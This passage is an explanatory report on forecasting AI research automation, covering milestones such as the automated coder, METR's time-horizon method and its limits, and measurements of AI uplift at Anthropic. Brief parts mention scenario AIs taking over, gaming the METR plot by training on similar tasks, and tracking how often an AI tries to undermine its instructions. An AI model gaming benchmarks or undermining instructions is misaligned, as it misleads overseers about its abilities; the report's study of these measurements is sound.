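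AC is also easier to reach than SC because it doesn't require 30 times human speed. It is probably a better milestone too. A company could automate all its coding with agents only ten times as fast as people, and those agents would still fall short of SC. AC also accounts for uneven skills. An AI might write 95% of a company's code very well but be unable to write the other 5%, and if the company needs that part, it still has to keep its engineers. A test that averaged scores across a list of skills could miss this.

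Engineers can still be useful after a company reaches AC. In AI 2027's account of June 2027, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast as it would without AI. Removing its people would reduce that to five times as fast, while removing the AIs would return it to the old pace. OpenBrain would much rather lose the people than the AIs, but it still benefits from keeping them. A company could pass the same kind of test for coding without laying anyone off.

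### What an outsider can see of AC

This makes AC hard to observe. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader objected that no company faces the choice in the definition. A company that made either choice would suffer badly and fall behind its competitors, so even trying it would provide little evidence about whether the company had reached AC. The exception is a company that could fire its engineers with almost no effect, but it would have passed AC long before. One of the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives they had considered "all seemed worse".

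Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its engineers' salaries. Outsiders might be able to estimate this, but spending depends on price and use, so it doesn't show whether AI could do the work alone. By August 2026, OpenAI's heaviest users were already spending far more on AI than an ordinary salary, though OpenAI's agents still struggled with complex inference code. Spending could also stay low after AC if competition made AI cheap.

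A company could get closer to an answer by giving some projects only to AIs and others only to people without AI. This would show which group did better over a month or two, but not whether the company's software would still work after a year without engineers. The company would also have to decide who counts as a software engineer when researchers write code and many engineers mostly manage agents.

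Forecasters who use this definition disagree about what it requires. One way to estimate when AC will arrive is to ask what time horizon a system would need, using tasks it completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median answer was tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland's was tasks that take 125 years. They differ partly in how they count work that many people do in parallel, and partly in how reliable they think the AI must be. Two people who agree on the wording of the definition could therefore disagree about whether the same test results show that a company has reached AC.

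### Comparing goals and milestones

The table below compares the companies' goals with the scenario milestones, using the current version of SAR. It also includes the "powerful AI" that Anthropic has predicted. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of this AI, which exceeds the most capable humans, works alone on tasks that take hours to weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

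| System | Task scope | Human direction | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined research tasks, some taking a person a few days | People assign the tasks and judge the results | Success on sampled tasks, with OpenAI's help |
| Automated Coder | All software engineering at a leading AI company | No human engineers needed, but people can still direct the research | Only indirect signs, such as hiring and spending |
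| Superhuman coder | All coding in AI research, at 30 times the top coder's speed | People can still choose the experiments | Speed and cost on sampled tasks, with the company's help |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | "Larger research projects" | Supervision, of an unstated amount | Finished projects and their logs, with OpenAI's help |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All coding, plus the choice of experiments, at the best researchers' level | None needed | Only indirect signs, such as faster progress |
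| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Work in many fields, above the best humans | Someone sets a task and answers questions about it | Work in many fields, once customers can use it |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None needed | Work in many occupations, once customers can use it |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far above the best humans | None needed | Results beyond the best experts in many fields |

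OpenAI's intern is a less demanding milestone than AC because it only has to complete some tasks, while an AC has to do everything that a company's engineers do, including the hardest parts. An AC could do most of an intern's work, since a well-defined research task mostly involves writing and running code, but it would not necessarily be good at explaining a surprising result.

The automated researcher probably falls between the intern and SAR, but it could come before or after AC. A system that writes perfect code but has poor judgment could replace every engineer and still waste a month-long project on the wrong experiments. Another system might finish half of such projects, enough to meet the project version of OpenAI's goal, but be unable to maintain the software that the whole company depends on. If OpenAI announced an automated researcher, forecasters therefore could not tell from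 the announcement alone whether AC had arrived.

SAR is above both, since a SAR must also qualify as an AC, and a system with the best researchers' taste should be able to handle larger projects. However, reaching OpenAI's goal would be weak evidence of how close SAR was, because people can still choose the question and write the brief in the project version. That version therefore hardly tests research taste, the skill that separates SAR from AC.

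Differences in supervision and limits on computing power make closer comparisons impossible. An AC is allowed to use 5% of the company's computing power, and a SAR only about another 1% to choose experiments, while OpenAI has set no limit for its researcher. A system that used a third of OpenAI's chips could therefore meet the company's goal without qualifying as an AC or a SAR. OpenAI's goal also describes a system that works under supervision, whereas the AC and SAR milestones depend on what would happen without people. An outsider might not be able to tell whether a company was closely supervising a SAR it didn't trust or a weaker system that needed help.

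Milestones that are easier to observe may be more useful for planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, proposes two signs that should make governments revise their assumptions about long timelines: AI that completes multiweek software projects alone, and substantial automation of more than half of AI research. These resemble the project and share versions of OpenAI's goal, and a company could reach either without reaching AC or SAR.

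### Is a story a good way to forecast?

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing out a full scenario made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. For example, Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write a second ending in which the world slowed down long enough to solve alignment even if it proved hard, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic. A forecaster who only gave a date for superintelligence would not have run into this problem. Lifland also thinks a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument and gives critics something definite to disagree with.

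Scenarios also contain many details that people can check. In AI 2027 the stock market rises 30% in 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By its authors' own count, events have so far moved somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. But the scenario is harder to prove wrong than its precise dates suggest, because its authors wrote that the advances they placed in 2027 might plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, a year's events could take five years. Readers can use the details to measure how far off the scenario is, but they still have to decide how large an error should count as failure.

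The main objection is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Lifland agrees that it makes the story less likely. AI 2027 gives its misaligned AI a particular set of goals, for example, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He and his coauthors tried to get the most important points right and filled in the rest, knowing that many of the details were unlikely.

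Always choosing the most likely event would cause a different problem. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, yet the chance of it happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contained too few such events, though adding more would have given critics more implausible details to attack.

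Another objection is that a single path hides the range of possible futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. CFG's *The future of AI* also describes five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Planners can test a policy against each future. Sarma and colleagues also recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date.

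AI 2027's two endings only partly answer this objection, because they share the same events until the autumn of 2027. They show uncertainty about whether the AIs take over, but not about when coding is automated. Sets of contrasting scenarios have the opposite weakness, because if five stories cover most possibilities and none has a probability, hardly any outcome could show that the forecasters were wrong. A single dated story is more useful for judging forecasters, provided they also publish their probabilities. AI 2027 meets this condition, but its title uses the forecasters' most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. Some confusion about their views was therefore predictable, and a title without a year would have reduced it.

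### A scenario as a recommendation

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. The stated aim of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and it made no recommendations. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported Plan A as a proposal to slow AI development.

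Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves realistically and tries to thwart it when that serves its own interests. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they stop making AIs more capable once they are about as capable as the greatest human experts, and use them to work on alignment. Alexander describes the plan as a floor, meaning that anyone with a different AI policy should be able to show that it leads to an outcome at least as good.

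Plan A never predicted that there would be such a treaty, so the lack of one by 2030 would not make it wrong. It does claim to be plausible enough to aim for, which people can dispute. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, and that the plan ignores this possibility. The plan also depends on predictions about what would follow if the United States acted as it describes. If an American president offered China this deal and China refused, that would be evidence against Plan A, but the prediction can't be tested unless someone makes the offer.

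## Testing whether AI systems can do research work

Outsiders can't observe most of these milestones directly, but they can give research tasks to a public model and count how many it completes. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind.

RE-Bench, from 2024, had only seven AI research tasks, each of which took people at least eight hours. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critique by Witkin, METR combined them with 97 software tasks from a set called HCAST and 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less to make its first time-horizon graph in March 2025. The RE-Bench tasks were then among the longest in the collection. An eight-hour task is now well within the time horizon of the best public models.

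### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it did this for the 228 tasks in the version introduced in January 2026. Software engineers made about four attempts at a typical task, with the same instructions and automatic scoring as the models. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three engineers finished a task in two, four and eight hours and a fourth failed, its length would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid attempts and used an expert's figure instead.

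Next, METR runs the model several times on each task and records whether each run succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t lowers the left-hand side by β.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of six task lengths. These numbers are invented, but the curve is the best fit to them.

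| Task length for a skilled person | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 16 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 23% |

The curve crosses 50% at four hours, so the model has a four-hour time horizon. The curve's slope, β, is about 0.6. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports roughly the same average slope for METR's original data.

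The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the task has to be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. That makes it about a fifth as long, or 48 minutes in this example. Real models show a similar gap. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

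Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on hard tasks can change the estimate for easy ones. Suppose the model in the table improves from 4 successes to 10 on 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on everything else. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises to 6.7 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to 34 minutes, even though the model is no worse at any task. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) acknowledged this problem and called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". In early 2026, commenters on the blog post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that 80% horizons were no longer rising as fast as 50% ones. They suggested that training had slowed or that the 50% estimates were noisy. A flatter curve could also have contributed.

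Higher reliability is even harder to measure. The formula would give the model in the table a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds, but this number would mean very little. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If errors made 2% of the tasks at each length impossible, no model could reach 99% reliability.

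The formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, they found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The graph probably exaggerates the progress between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had one of about 40 minutes in late 2024. It doesn't exaggerate progress among more recent models in this way, because their horizons are all well over 30 minutes.

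### Running out of hard tasks

A test can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails many of the tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

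Statistical choices also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. The shortage of long tasks made the graph easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so a company could raise its model's estimated horizon considerably by training it on similar problems, even if the model then solved only one or two more tasks.

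METR had already tried to add harder tasks, and in January it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to time people doing them. It pays its engineers at least $50 an hour, so one person's work on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do such a task.

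### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published results from a new set of tasks, TH2, some of which take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth in a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025.

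These figures don't quite match. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months, not 3.6. The difference is small and could arise because the early figure comes from an easier set of tasks, and because a trend line fitted to many models doesn't have to pass through the first and last. Still, it is a reason to use METR's fitted trend for the pace and the 27 hours for the current level, without calculating one from the other. *METR Time Horizons* had put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, so switching to the new tasks has not revealed a slowdown.

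In direct comparisons at METR, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimization tasks. An optimization task, such as making a program run as fast as possible, has no pass mark, so people and models are compared by their best results. This is stronger evidence than a time horizon in one respect, because nobody has to estimate how long a person would take to succeed. But once a model beats everyone METR can recruit, the human results no longer help show how much better the next model is.

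An independent check suggests that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from two or three people or an expert's guess. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which would put the current record anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

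### Tasks that need judgment

Researchers spend much of their time on questions that no program can score, and TH2's checkable tasks leave these out. METR therefore tested models on some tasks that people have to judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which is a large part of METR's own work, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, which have no answer key, to test whether the models could recognize good reasoning.

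The models also scored the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is consistent with the staff's verdict if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run, as might be true of a junior employee's first proposals. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the lack of useful designs doesn't show that the models had made no progress.

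It is much harder to say how fast they are improving. A coding task can be run hundreds of times, with a clear result each time, whereas each evaluation design takes up an expert's time, and experts may disagree. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" also has no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

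### Did METR time the right people?

Witkin thinks the data on human times is too poor to support meaningful conclusions from the original graph. METR found most of the engineers it timed through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed, so most people earned more by working slowly. They were also new to the problems. When METR compared some of them with its own staff engineers on problems in METR's code, the staff were 5 to 18 times as fast.

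These are good reasons to doubt that a model can do "27 hours" of human work, since an expert who knows the code might need only a few hours for the same task. They are weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If every human time were five times too long, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to 5.4 hours and last year's one-hour horizon to 12 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Witkin replied that the errors may not be the same for every task. A very short task takes everyone about the same time, while an expert's knowledge could save days on a long one. If so, the times for long tasks would be the most inflated, and models would be improving more slowly than they appear to on the graph. ErnestScribbler raised the related concern that METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. In its January note, METR argued that such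 errors would hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. It was less sure about the more recent acceleration, because most of its longer tasks had estimated rather than measured human times.

Suppose, for example, that METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but its 27-hour tasks take only nine. A measured 27-fold increase in horizons would then really be a 9-fold increase. That is two thirds as many doublings, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.4 months. Even with an error this large, horizons would still grow more than fourfold in a year. Witkin's argument could therefore undermine the claim that progress sped up, but only a much larger error could eliminate the growth itself.

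Another weakness of the 2025 graph is that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR can reduce this problem by writing new tasks and keeping them private, but it can't run them on older models that have been withdrawn.

### Clean tasks and real work

In the original paper, METR listed several ways its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work: a program scores the answers, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model available in early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time.

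Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, as a person would. Within software, OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a freelance job and a model's chance of completing it, although expensive jobs should generally take longer. METR described this result as unexplained in its January note. If task length doesn't predict success for some kinds of work, a time horizon for that work has no clear meaning.

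The way companies train AI models makes it harder to close the gap between performance on tests and performance in real work. Companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training process reinforces whatever succeeded. This works best when a program can check the answer. Companies can therefore train on any task that METR can score automatically, and METR concedes that to avoid overstating models' real abilities, it would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may be much weaker elsewhere.

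Some evidence from inside the companies suggests that the gap is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on their employees' real tasks. For September 2026, extrapolating from METR's graph using benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the one from Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

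Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's update found a *50%* horizon of up to 27 hours. With the usual slope, the 80% horizon would be about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times the figure for OpenAI instead of 133 times. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible as described. If a fifth of them were, no model could have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam considers this objection in an addendum, and it is a reason to look at success rates for each task length before relying on a single horizon. Still, a 27-fold gap is hard to dismiss, and OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

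METR responds to most of these objections by saying that people have read too much into the graph. In a January note, it says that a 50% horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate shorter tasks to AI, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. METR does stand by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks. TH2 strengthens that claim by adding tasks long enough that current models fail them, and the judgment tasks begin to measure what the graph leaves out. Neither makes the automatically scored tasks much more like a job with colleagues and changing goals.

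### What a tester could conclude about an intern

If the longest tasks in OpenAI's description of an intern take a person three working days, or 24 hours, they are slightly shorter than the longest horizon METR has measured. The best public models should then complete about half of clean software tasks of that length. This is good evidence that models have the ability OpenAI described for at least some tasks, but not that a research team could rely on it. With a slope of 0.6, the same model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about five and a half hours, and it would do worse on instructions written by a busy colleague than on METR's.

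A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If models failed nearly all clean three-day tasks, they would almost certainly fail messier ones, which would cast doubt on a company's claim to have an intern. Models succeed at about half of the clean tasks, and only the company has the data to show how much worse they do on its own work. Outside testers can sometimes see such data but not publish it. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in October, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

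### What a tester could conclude about a researcher

The results are less informative about the automated researcher. The project version of OpenAI's goal requires 20 successes in 40 month-long projects. If METR's curve still applied at 160 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 18% of such projects, or about 7 of the 40. But METR warns against reading much into horizons of months, because its tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length involve working with other people. A model might do better than 18% if it could ask questions and get feedback, as the project version allows, or far worse if it pursued a misunderstanding for weeks.

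A longer horizon also would not show that a system had research taste. In METR's tasks, someone else has already decided what is worth doing, so a model could complete all of them without choosing between two promising ideas. Asking a model to design an evaluation comes closer to testing this, since a good design depends on knowing which questions matter. A more direct test would be to let a model choose a research direction and see whether it produced useful results. That could take months, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the model might be out of date before the results were known.

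## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A model that succeeds in half its attempts at a three-day task might save a research team weeks of work or only give the team more to check. Finding out which requires measuring the research itself. The simplest way is to ask the researchers. The most ambitious is to measure how fast a company's models improve and then work out how much of the change is due to AI.

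### Asking the staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users on its staff reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a summary that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, and they reported a median uplift of about 4x. By November, Cotra reported, staff were informally estimating their uplift from internal models at about 12x. These estimates come from different groups of people, so they don't reliably show how fast uplift rose.

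The March poll asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The last condition excludes work that people took on only because AI was available. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to this for four years, so counting it as four years saved would greatly overstate the uplift.

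Even a carefully worded question requires people to imagine doing their job without tools they use every day, and they seem to be bad at this. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers thought AI had cut their working time by about 20% when it had added about 20%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their estimated speedup of 4x would really be about 2.7x, though an error measured with early-2025 tools may not apply to later ones.

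Few people outside Anthropic accept the figure of 4, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having the staff do everything four times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, posted just before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that AI made research engineering 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the spring. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey, in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people rarely give calibrated answers to such surveys.

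A survey could still help track change. If staff always overestimated their speed by the same factor, a doubling in their answers would reflect a real doubling. Anthropic would have to ask the same people the same question every few months, and even then, excitement about a new model might push the answers up.

### Timing people with and without AI

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then measure the uplift as the difference in working time. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI slowed them down by 20%. Critics of AI coding tools still cite this result, but the models tested are now far out of date.

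METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The measured speedup was only about 1.04 to 1.2 times, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, said the data were unreliable for estimating the true effect. Many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made their times hard to interpret. For example, a developer who supervises four agents for an hour records an hour on each task but gives each one an average of 15 minutes of attention.

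The refusals probably bias the estimate downward, because the people who gain the most from AI also lose the most by giving it up. Suppose AI makes five developers three times as fast and another five 1.2 times as fast. The geometric average speedup is 1.9. If four of the first five refuse to take part, the average among the remaining six is 1.4, so even a perfectly randomized trial would miss most of the effect.

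This problem gets worse as AI improves, so trials that compare AI with no AI may soon be impossible to run with representative people. METR's later experiment with Fable 5 avoided this by giving the comparison group an older model. Few people will refuse to work with a model from last winter, but such a trial can only measure the gain since then.

### Counting code

Companies already keep records of code, so measuring output this way requires no guesses or volunteers. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, it wrote more than 80%. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

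Kwa argues that this eightfold rise implies a labor uplift above 2. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that research output depends equally on code and on all other work, so that output is proportional to √(code × other work). Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would then give √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how far extra code can make up for a lack of thinking and discussion. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is low when each kind of work is nearly useless without the other and high when one can easily replace the other. Kwa's equations give almost the same uplift across a wide range:

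| Elasticity between coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time then spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (each needs the other) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code can replace much other work) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When other work is a bottleneck, people write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees most of their coding time for the bottleneck. When code can replace other work, people spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code. These two effects nearly cancel out.

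The argument is weaker on code quality. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's would be, Kwa's rough central figure, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

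Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, and that newer models are not much wordier, so longer code can't explain most of the rise since then. This is a good answer on length but not on value, because people are more likely to write things they don't need when code is easier to produce. Kwa's own estimate, after adjusting for these effects, is about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by having a model remove the unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left.

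The disagreement matters less for overall AI progress than it seems to. On Redwood Research's formula, a labor uplift of 2.8 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.2 times as fast. Other impressive figures from inside Anthropic also translate into smaller gains in overall progress. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

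### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a chart of the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the level of automation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

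A chart like this is better than a single percentage because it separates tasks AI helps with from tasks it runs. But the share of tasks AI does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Even if AI did 80% of a team's tasks instantly, the speedup would depend on how much time the other 20% took. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, although AI's research taste has so far lagged behind its coding.

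Anthropic tested its models' judgment on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This method favors the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the figures don't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

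Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of metrics in March 2026, several of which would fill gaps in the evidence above. A record of how researchers spend their time would show which row of the table on coding and other work is most accurate. Further speeding up coding will add little if Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time on it, because other work is then the bottleneck, but it could still add a lot if they spend 83%.

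Another metric is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to things like computing power rather than people. It should rise as AI replaces labor, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for larger training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with other metrics, such as the number of researchers and how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders can estimate both at least roughly from public sources.

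The other metrics cover effects that a speed figure leaves out. Companies could survey safety teams and capabilities teams separately to see if AI speeds up one more than the other. They could also track the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, which Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap. To do this, they would record which important decisions people leave to AI, what agents have permission to do, how many errors get past human reviewers, and how often an AI tries to undermine its instructions. If AI were making more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be worrying even if research were no faster.

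Most of these metrics depend on companies measuring themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026. A METR team worked inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen staff members and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

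METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores ten points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain that takes about eight months at the old rate and four at the new one.

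The confidence interval reflects uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data. When METR made other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The strongest reason for caution is that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case the comparison understates its progress.

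Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment also drew on other evidence, most of which Anthropic did not let METR publish. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

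METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If METR is right, most of this acceleration has come from AI making people faster rather than replacing them.

### Separating AI from everything else

Anthropic's training runs, staff and chip supply were already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier pace. An input can explain an acceleration only if its own growth sped up. METR checked this for training compute and was confident that compute did not cause the acceleration.

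It would also take a very large number of extra staff to matter. If Anthropic had 50% more researchers than its earlier growth would have given it, and the extra researchers were as useful as the rest, Redwood Research's formula implies that algorithmic progress would be 1.5^0.55, or 1.25, times as fast, and overall progress 1.17 times as fast. A similar surplus of chips for experiments would make overall progress about 1.13 times as fast. Both together would fall well short of doubling the speed of progress.

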